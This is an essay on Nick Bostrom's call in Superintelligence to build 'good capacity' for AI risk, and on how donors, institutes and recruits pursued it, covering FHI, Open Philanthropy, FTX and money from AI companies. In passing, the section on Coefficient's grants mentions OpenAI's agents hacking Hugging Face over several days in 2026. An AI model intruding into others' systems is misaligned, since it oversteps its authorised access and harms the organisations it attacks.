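# Bostrom's recommendation to build "good capacity" for AI risk

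## What Bostrom recommends and how he argues for it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and how people might survive building one. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when the book came out. He thinks machine intelligence might go from roughly human level to superintelligence very fast, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He also thinks its makers would probably get only one chance to make the result safe. Failure could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic reduction in what humanity could have become. He calls the task of keeping such a machine in check the control problem.

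Most of the book concerns how superintelligence might arise and how people might control it. In the last chapter, "Crunch time" (pages 255 to 260), Bostrom asks what people should do now, when nobody can say with much confidence which actions help. He recommends strategic analysis and capacity-building. Strategic analysis is the search for ideas that could overturn current views of what to do. Capacity-building means gathering people, money, institutions and habits of reasoning that can serve whichever problem proves important. Under the heading "Building good capacity" he asks for informed donors, for recruits who care about safety, and for AI projects whose members would act on bad news about their own work.

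### Problems with a deadline

The chapter's argument starts from a joke about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. A colleague of Bostrom's likes to say that the medal proves its winner could have done something important and didn't. The joke rests on the idea that a discovery's value lies in making information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. If other mathematicians would have proved the theorem ten years later, the winner has given the world ten extra years' use of it. Those years may be worth very little, but they are worth a great deal if someone puts the result to use at once, or builds on it in further work that is itself important and urgent. The fair comparison is between that value and the value of whatever else so able a person could have done in the same time.

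Bostrom applies the same argument to academic philosophy. He argues that a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human minds, would answer the old questions better than today's scholars can, so those questions can wait as long as humanity has competent successors to leave them to. He gives priority to work that people must finish before an intelligence explosion. In an endnote on page 304, he softens this a little by saying that he does not want everyone to give up pure mathematics and is suggesting only that some of the best minds might move to more urgent work at the margin.

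### How to choose among urgent problems

A problem's urgency is not enough reason to work on it, because solving some problems does harm. Bostrom's example is technical work in AI. A result that advances machine intelligence more than the methods of controlling it may leave the world worse off. It is hard to know which problems are harmful to solve.

Bostrom's talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, from 9 July 2014, shows how hard this can be. He asked whether "we" should fund nanotechnology, and each new consideration changed the answer. Nanotechnology could provide better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it. But terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, though, and it is better that responsible people do, so funding it seems right again. But the responsible countries are already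 ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time to prepare, so the funding should be withheld. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, so work should start at once. But superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence, so superintelligence should come first and people should oppose the funding. Opposing it, however, would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters most, so they should keep quiet.

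Each step here is a crucial consideration, meaning an idea or argument that could overturn a view of what to do rather than just adjust it. Bostrom calls the sequence a deliberation ladder, and he saw no reason to think it ended where he stopped. Someone who has seen the answer reverse six times has reason to look for actions that would still make sense if it reversed again.

In the book, therefore, Bostrom prefers problems of robustly positive value, meaning that a solution would help across a wide range of scenarios. The means should also be acceptable from a wide range of moral views. And he wants problems that are elastic, meaning that one extra unit of effort solves them much faster or much more fully. More kindness in the world would be good in almost any scenario, but nobody has a breakthrough idea for producing it. World peace is also inelastic, because so many people already work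 on it, against such obstacles, that a few more would probably change little.

Some AI researchers thought AI risk itself did not meet the elasticity criterion. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the closing post of an online reading group on the book, includes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng compared work on "evil" AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, and said he did not know how to be productive on something so far off. One reader replied that people would easily notice an overcrowded Mars but might miss the moment when technical safety work becomes possible. Ng's objection also applies less to building capacity than to technical work, because a donor can learn to judge research proposals before anyone knows which proposals will matter.

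### Is the preference for robust actions a mistake?

Another reader of Grace's post criticized the robustness test. Preferring actions that are good under many assumptions to actions with the highest expected value sounded to this reader like ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones even when the best guess favours the unknown. Someone trying to do the most good would seem to have no reason for that preference.

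In an invented example, plan A does 10 units of good whatever happens, while plan B does 100 units of good if a certain theory about AI is right and 80 units of harm if it is wrong. If a planner puts the chance that the theory is wrong at 40%, plan B's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, nearly three times plan A's. But the 40% is only a guess, and the real figure could lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. At 60%, plan B's expected value is −8. A planner who picks plan A because of that worst case is showing ambiguity aversion.

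The same reader then offered a decent reply. People may overestimate the benefits of their own plans and underestimate the harms. If so, the planner's 40% estimate of the chance of error is too low, not just uncertain. At 50%, plan B is worth only as much as plan A (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10), so underestimating the chance of error by a little over ten percentage points is enough to make plan B the wrong choice. Plan A is not exposed to this bias. Preferring robust plans would then correct for optimism and increase expected value. The reader found this argument plausible but pointed out that Bostrom had not made it.

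Bostrom came closer to the reply from bias in the talk, where he advised anyone struck by a radical new argument to assume that expected values have changed less than they seem to have, because new crucial considerations keep turning up. But this advice is about how far to trust the latest argument, not about overrating one's own plans. The reply from bias also supports something weaker than the test in the book. If plan B promised 1,000 units of good instead of 100, ordinary optimism would not explain the difference, and the cautious choice would be a bad one.

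One can defend robustness more directly by denying that expected value is the right standard. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose that under radical uncertainty people should ask what outcome is good enough and then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this norm for long-term policy and discuss two challenges to it. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* starts from the fact that some philosophers now think ambiguity aversion is permissible, so calling Bostrom's position ambiguity averse does not by itself refute it.

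Bostrom's stated reason is more open to objection. He favors robust problems to limit the risk of doing active harm, which is a concern about what the actor causes. *On the desire to make a difference* argues that, under uncertainty, wanting to make a difference can diverge from wanting the world to be better, and can then conflict with benevolence. This problem applies to a donor who avoids plan B mainly so as not to be the one who caused the harm. The argument from bias avoids it and is probably the better ground for the test.

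### Why analysis and capacity are supposed to pass

Bostrom argues in three sentences on page 257 that his two recommendations meet the tests. He writes that we can be relatively confident that more insight and more capacity are better, and that a small extra investment can make a relatively large difference. He also considers the work urgent, because early gains make later efforts more effective and so may compound.

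The first of these is a claim about sign, meaning whether more of something makes the outcome better or worse. The claim is significant because Bostrom thinks few things have an obvious sign. Insight and capacity look unusually safe compared with his other examples. On page 241, he tentatively concludes that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable, since it leaves less time to solve the control problem. In the talk, he found the sign of economic growth very hard to tell. He also imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who saves everyone some time by setting up a mailing list, and may make the world slightly worse by helping AI progress.

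Bostrom gives no figures for elasticity. He argues that the field was "little prospected" and that important insights might be easy to find. That was a reasonable guess about a very small field in 2014, but it becomes weaker as more people enter the field. Early work can compound because good recruits attract others and an early insight can redirect all later funding. Bad early choices presumably compound as well. Later critics have questioned both the timing and whether the overall effect is positive.

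Strategic analysis is the search for crucial considerations, in ethics as well as in factual questions. Bostrom says there is no established method for this search, and that missing a single crucial consideration could make people's best efforts as harmful as those of a soldier fighting on the wrong side. But he also thinks more strategic information could be harmful in some cases, as in his model of teams racing to build AI, which he refers back to in an endnote on page 304. He adds that people may need more analysis of dangerous information, and that this analysis might itself turn up dangerous information.

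### What makes capacity good

Analysis is of little use if nobody can act on it, so Bostrom wants what he calls a support base of people and donors who take the future seriously, can pay for research now, and can redirect their resources when other priorities emerge. This approach is attractive because nobody has to know the right priority in advance.

Bostrom would like this base to include a network of donors who give rationally, know about existential risk and can tell good remedies from bad ones. He thinks early donors matter most, because they may shape the field's culture before people with more mercenary motives become established. Their first job is to recruit. He thinks it could be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to fill the field with people who genuinely care about safety and want to find out what is true, partly because such people tend to attract similar people.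 He does not say how much progress would be too much to give up.

Donors may also need to know about more than existential risk. In the talk, Bostrom used a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* counters that people can substantially influence the long-term future in other ways, so following Maxipok can lead to poor or even harmful decisions. If that is right, donors who know only about existential risk will miss some of what matters, though a support base that can redirect its money should be able to accept this and adjust.

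Two endnotes to chapter 14, both on page 300, concern quality. In the main text Bostrom argues that the speed of technological and social change matters chiefly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it reaches the dangerous step. In endnote 8 he adds that preparedness should be measured by how favourable conditions actually are and how well placed the key decision makers are to act, not by effort. By that standard, a thousand safety researchers would add rather little if no decision maker listened to them.

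In endnote 10, Bostrom reports what he calls an anecdotal impression that the people then seriously interested in the control problem were exceptionally intelligent. He expected the field to be "flooded with mediocrities and cranks" if it became fashionable. This is in tension with his call to build the field up, because the money and attention that bring in the recruits he wants also make the field fashionable.

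### The samurai and the octopus

Donors and recruits will not help if the people building AI ignore what they learn, so good capacity also includes what Bostrom calls social epistemology, meaning how well a group finds, shares, guards and acts on information. On page 258 he imagines a team that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI. The system is finally making real progress, and with a bit more work it might be useful and profitable. Then someone raises a crucial consideration which indicates that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. The team can abandon its design and all its progress, which Bostrom compares to a dishonoured samurai killing himself. Or it can respond with motivated scepticism, which he compares to a worried octopus disappearing behind a cloud. He would much rather have AI developed by a team that reliably abandons its design in such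 cases. In an endnote, he thanks Carl Shulman for stressing the point.

This is a hard case because the other approach is only "a bit" safer, and Bostrom allows that the evidence may consist of uncertain allegations and speculative reasoning, while the loss to the team is certain. Where the danger is extinction, a small gain in safety could still justify the loss. But a team that scrapped its work at every allegation would never finish anything, and some allegations are wrong, so scepticism is not always a way to obscure the issue, like an octopus's ink. The example seems to call for a team that examines findings fairly even when they threaten its work, and then does what they require, which is the quality the samurai represents.

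As part of social epistemology, Bostrom also wants AI projects to be able to keep dangerous information from leaking. He expects academics to find this especially difficult because they are used to publishing. He gives no rule for deciding what to withhold. He discussed the subject at length in a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. There he judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term effects complex, with some forms of openness plausibly good for both present and future generations.

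### Powers and their use

Bostrom explained what "good" means here most clearly in the July talk. As one remedy for undiscovered crucial considerations, he suggested building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, focusing "less on powers and more on the propensity to use powers well". He admitted that this was vague and that some further consideration might show it to be wrong. The suggestion is also broader than the support base in the book, because it concerns a whole civilisation rather than one field.

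In the talk, Bostrom also sets a standard that good capacity has trouble meeting. He wanted "signposts", goals that people can be sure are good and that are also "visible from afar", so that anyone can tell whether a given action brings the goal closer. "Maximise expected value" is a good goal, but it doesn't help people choose between everyday actions. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but nobody knows whether more of them would be better. Each part of capacity has one of these problems. Money and staff are easy to count, but it is less certain that more of them helps. A propensity to use them well is good almost by definition, but very hard to measure.

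Bostrom's own example was the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. He called faster and better growth of the movement "robustly good". He was speaking at an effective altruism conference, and he described his whole list of signposts as very tentative.

### How little the passage contains

"Building good capacity" has three paragraphs and a little over 400 words, in a book with 260 pages of main text. Bostrom does not mention governments in it. The measures he lists next are technical safety research, which he warns could in some cases also speed up AI, and better practices and public commitments to safety among AI researchers. He gives world politics half a sentence, saying that people might occasionally find a chance to make it more harmonious. He says more about cooperation between AI projects in chapter 14, but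 he leaves most of the institutional design to others there too.

In an early review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) praised Bostrom's book highly but found its final chapters fairly abstract and short of concrete suggestions. Citing page 258, he objected that Bostrom does not explain how to make scientific and engineering cultures more conscious of safety. The objection is fair, because Bostrom writes that it is "not easy" to build institutions willing to behave like the samurai, then moves on to secrecy in the next sentence.

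## The case for building capacity first, and what its supporters built

Bostrom left the practical side of capacity-building to others, and effective altruists did much of it. They started with money and people because, if a theory of AI risk turns out to be wrong, able researchers can change subject and donors can fund somebody else, while a laboratory set up to pursue only that theory is of little use.

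Suppose funders think two research programmes are equally likely to matter, and only one of them will. An institute specialising in one programme does 100 units of good if that programme matters and none otherwise, so its expected value is 50. Generalists do only 80 units, because they know less, but they can join whichever programme proves important. If the funders are sure to find out in time which one matters, the generalists' expected value is 80. If the funders never find out, the generalists have to guess, and their expected value is 40. With a chance q of finding out in time, it is 40 + 40q, which exceeds the institute's 50 once q passes 25%. The argument therefore holds only if people are likely enough to learn which programme matters in time, which is why capacity-building depends on strategic analysis.

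Supporters also argue that organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that money today is therefore worth more than money in two years. It expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be large enough to spend them well.

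People had already redirected resources in this way before Bostrom recommended it. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, then largely wound that work down in the early 2010s as machine learning advanced. Effective altruism began with global poverty. Toby Ord, an early FHI researcher, and the philosopher Will MacAskill were recruiting people to give away a tenth of their income from about 2009, and the movement only later put much of its money and talent into existential risk.

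### The first large donors

Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* and gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Brundage reported that $1.5 million of this would go to a centre under Bostrom. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes the centre as a joint Oxford-Cambridge project to work out AI policies before anyone builds superhuman AI. By September 2016 its researchers had produced three papers, including Bostrom's on openness, and held two workshops. A research programme on AI governance grew out of the centre. About three years in, Jade Leung, a researcher there, said the team still lacked robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has outlasted FHI. Musk's money funded researchers and an institution well before it produced answers, as one would expect of spending on capacity.

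Open Philanthropy mattered far more in the long run. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Like other effective altruists, its staff look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and they judged that AI risk met these criteria.

The University of Oxford's *AI*, an impact case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, gives the book some of the credit. The university counts $114,813,767 that Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk from 2015 onwards. There is good evidence that the book had some influence. Open Philanthropy recommended it when explaining its choice of field, and the chief executive named it as one of the things that had convinced him. But Bostrom's influence on this donor did not come only from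 the book. In a testimonial, Open Philanthropy also credited his separate work on "astronomical waste", which concerns how much value humanity loses if a vast future comes late or never.

Oxford had an incentive to claim a lot, since UK funding bodies use the assessment to allocate research money. Its figure of over seven million people reached looks like the sum of 4.8 million and 2.2 million views of Bostrom's TED talk, and people who watched the talk did not necessarily read the book. The case study does not mention the three paragraphs on capacity. Good Ventures and GiveWell were both at work before 2014, so the book probably helped to redirect an existing donor.

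The sums have since grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about three times the total Oxford had counted. It gives only a combined figure for the three areas, so the share that went to recruiting and training is unclear.

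One of Coefficient's recent grants would be a good example for Bostrom's chapter. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its long-standing funding of Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, supports the argument for flexible capacity more directly. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate. The people who could examine the incident already worked in the field, so nobody had to plan for it years ahead.

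### What FTX did to the idea of a good donor

Bostrom wanted the field's early funders to be "astute and altruistic". Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to be both. He was a billionaire and an effective altruist, and his Future Fund promised large sums to causes concerned with the long-term future. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022, every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning their giving. Ord was one of the few who seemed reluctant.

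FTX collapsed late that year, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Charities that had counted on Future Fund grants were left short of money, and the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of money already paid. The scandal also damaged the reputations of FHI and effective altruism as a whole.

Supporters drew mostly practical lessons. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, said in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Anschell of Coefficient urged organisations to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the next wave of money arrives. Both are sensible, but neither would have exposed Bankman-Fried in 2021, when FTX's wealth was easy to see but hardly anyone could check how he had got it. Bostrom's conditions for a good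 donor cover knowledge and motives, but a dishonest donor can be knowledgeable and lie about their motives.

### Money from AI companies

The next wave is likely to come from people who own shares in AI companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers and donors, gives rough estimates for the main funders:

| Funder | Background | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
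| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit, also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| SFF | Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, and some money may be counted twice. Still, Coefficient supplied more than 70% of the listed total in 2025 and is expected to supply a little over half in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, supplied nothing in 2025 and is expected to supply about a seventh of the total in 2026.

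Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could change the field's funding again. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to Pollard, and the company matches its employees' gifts of shares. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so Anthropic's staff are not yet a main source of the field's money, though they probably will be soon. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all charity, and AI safety would get only part of it.

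Even with thousands of donors instead of one funder, the value of all the gifts would depend on the same share price. In March 2026 the founders' pledge was worth an estimated $37.8 billion, a third of its value at flotation, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's value fell from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion within days of listing. Older funders may have the same exposure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought it might not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. That is right if share prices fall because AI progress slows. But if they fall because investors stop expecting profits while the research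 continues, the field loses funding it still needs.

The conflict of interest is harder to fix by adding funders. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient, describes how it could arise. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, and several other safety nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff.

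Donors could also shape the field without corrupting any reviewer, by funding the work they like. A critic in *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest, so their giving will converge even if some of them fund the company's opponents. The same critic concedes that employees of drug companies donate to critics of the industry, and that governments now pay for some safety work. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone is weak evidence of that, because Coefficient turns down many proposals, including some it considers good.

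Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to remove the personal side of the conflict by moving their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, so that they would not profit from it. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a similar step, which would spend gains on those investments on mosquito nets. Neither measure does much to reduce Coefficient's influence in the field. Coefficient has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots. Berger reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025.

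### Recruits

Coefficient now says people are scarcer than money. It reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own main limit is staff time. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million from Coefficient over three years.

FHI ran some of the early training. Its Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave young researchers time to find a useful subject, and the institute had doctoral scholarships and a summer programme for undergraduates. It also attracted the kind of recruit Bostrom had asked for. He told Ough about a man with a doctorate from Yale Law School who could have joined a top Manhattan law firm, but came as an unpaid intern to do office chores and stayed as a low-level administrator.

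Specialised organisations now do much of this work. BlueDot Impact has trained newcomers to AI safety since 2022. In 2026 it also began making fast grants to new projects and individuals, which the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects to reach about $4 million this year. Dozens of FHI's alumni now work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government, and opinions differ on how much good they do.

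### What recruits said had influenced them

In 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to find out which of these efforts had worked. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it surveyed 217 people, most of them doing or considering work to improve the long-term future. The survey was by invitation only, and staff and advisers mostly chose people they knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. Rose thought they had reached a substantial fraction of everyone who fit that description. If so, there were still very few such people six years after the book.

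Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to name, without prompting, the four factors that had most increased the good they could expect to do in the world. They gave 867 answers, including medical school and "my mom", and 45 to 50% of the answers clearly involved effective altruism or related communities. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent ratings for hindrance scored -1, -3 and -10. Open Philanthropy weighted each person's answers by its own guess at the value of that person's career.

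Before the survey, the team thought a few efforts might have had over 100 times the impact of the rest. In the results, the best effort had about 40 times the points of the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total. Organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, writings 20 to 30%, and groups and forums the rest. On the one measure that also included personal contact, about 30% of the credit went to specific people, which fits Bostrom's expectation that good recruits attract others.

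Seven influences scored well on every measure the team used: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism; local and university groups; FHI; and the works of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. *Superintelligence* is not listed separately among them. Respondents who credited "Nick Bostrom's works" might have meant the book or papers from a decade earlier, and the survey contains no evidence that a passage in the book's last chapter influenced anyone.

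The method favours organisations the funder already believed in. Open Philanthropy selected people whose careers it approved of, weighted them by how much it approved, and then asked what had helped them. OpenAI rose sharply in the weighted results because its employees tended to get high weights and to think well of their employer. The survey was not anonymous, and respondents ranked Open Philanthropy itself first or second when they saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted.

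Rose also warns that the data are mainly success stories. The survey did not include people whom these organisations had put off entirely. Most of the recorded influence probably dates from 2015 to 2018. The survey is decent evidence that community-building brought in people whom Open Philanthropy wanted, but it can't show that they would otherwise have done less good, or that the field is better for having them.

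### The growth and closure of Bostrom's institute

FHI, which Bostrom ran, is the closest thing to a test of his ideas. It started in 2005 with a small part of the technology entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired for general ability, freed his staff from teaching and protected them from much of academic life. The institute would pick a neglected subject, show that progress was possible, attract good people and then let the subject develop independently, as it did with AI governance.

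After the book, FHI attracted money and applicants easily. But it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze hiring and fundraising in late 2020. Staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to receive one small grant that both the donor and the university had already approved. During the pandemic, a funder offered to expand FHI's successful COVID-19 forecasts worldwide, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept. By June 2022, the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size.

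FHI was partly at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly and seriously harmed it. Cotton-Barratt's 2021 resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, including his neglect of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology along with an offensive email about race that he had sent in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it cleared him of holding racist views. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the closure.

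In a 2019 exercise on what might destroy FHI, many staff suggested some form of administrative trouble. They were right, but the institute could not adjust in time despite having donors and talent, partly because its staff valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave.

Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have arrived at AI governance, only later and with fewer experts. That is an achievement by the standard of Bostrom's joke about the Fields Medal. However, Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, considers a good part of FHI's research poor and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. Bostrom told Ough it was too early to say whether the institute had been a success, but he was confident it had helped humanity start deliberating about such questions earlier.

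## Whether more capacity reliably helps, and whether there is still time for it

FHI and its donors did good only if more capacity improves the outcome, and Bostrom thought people could be relatively confident that it does. The best evidence against him is the AI industry, because people founded some of the companies now building advanced AI partly because they feared it.

### How fear of AI helped to start AI companies

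In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also recommended *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December they and several others announced OpenAI. This matches one step of Bostrom's ladder about nanotechnology. In the next step, the extra effort shortens the time to prepare.

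In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in it, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but other evidence supports the part about DeepMind. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

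In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a donor to AI safety work, also granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. But the grant was probably over a fifth of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit, since OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

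Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, largely because of concerns about safety. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million. Without people who worried about AI risk, Anthropic would have lacked its founders and most of its early money.

Safety research then made the companies' products more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They trained a model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the robot's reward, which taught it to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion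 parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same technique.

### How much difference did it make?

OpenAI's growth also had causes unrelated to safety. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, 18 months before ChatGPT came out. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded. Such a steady trend would be expected if concern about safety made little difference, although OpenAI may have helped sustain the trend.

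Christiano defended his own work on similar grounds in 2023, arguing that researchers need to get the basic methods working before they can make progress on harder problems in alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend. He also thought that avoiding the technique would have delayed progress only until people noticed what the models could do, and that progress would then have been more sudden. This is plausible for such a simple idea, but Christiano is not a neutral judge of his own work.

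Another reply is that somebody was going to lead the industry anyway, and it is better to have people inside who care about safety. They can study models that outsiders can't access, and they can argue against a dangerous release. How much this helps depends on whether their employers listen.

Bostrom had warned that some safety research could speed up AI, so the history of ChatGPT does not contradict his chapter. The founding of the AI companies is harder to reconcile with it, because his warning was about technical work, not capacity. Anthropic's founders and first investors were much like the recruits and donors he wanted.

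The founders' statements and the early investments are good evidence that fear of AI affected who started companies like OpenAI and when. There is much less evidence on how much this sped up advanced AI, because nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without OpenAI. Google was doing similar work, so a speedup of many years is unlikely, but losing even one year would be serious if little time is left for safety work. Bostrom therefore seems too confident that more capacity helps on balance, though the evidence does not show that it does harm on balance.

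### Can anyone know the sign?

Some philosophers think the difficulty is much more general. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers the trivial act of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could have the same result, and nobody has any reason to think either possibility is more likely. Greaves argues that such possibilities cancel out in expected value.

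She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good.

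Recruiting people to worry about AI seems to be a case of this kind. Getting able people interested in the subject predictably leads some to do safety research and others to start AI companies. Greaves explores the idea that someone facing such a case should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. Recruiting might then have a higher expected value than doing nothing on some estimates and a lower one on others. Under the most permissive rule she considers, an action is acceptable unless some alternative beats it on every estimate, so recruiting and doing nothing would both be acceptable.

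In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) tentatively favoured actions aimed directly at the far future, because their long-run effects might be less obscure than those of bed nets, and called for much more research. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) goes further and recommends research and saving as "meta" options. Even if no known action is worth funding for its effects on the far future, research may well find one, provided that later governments or philanthropists pay attention to the results. The paper also calls it "overly pessimistic" to insist that funding AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But its case for meta options covers only part of what Bostrom meant by capacity, which also includes building a movement that, unlike a savings fund, might start an AI company.

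Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, rejects even the modest options. His argument, condensed from a series of 2025 essays, has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, a person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is too coarse, partly because many possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone, a problem he calls unawareness. He concludes that impartial altruism does not justify preferring any action to any other, though honesty and compassion can still guide people.

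Greaves and MacAskill had considered a similar worry. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to improve the far future and decides to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they have never thought of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer by adding a "catchall" possibility for everything one hasn't thought of, and then calculating as usual. DiGiovanni replies that any value given to the catchall is arbitrary. People also can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because each new discovery changes what they should expect of the effects still undiscovered.

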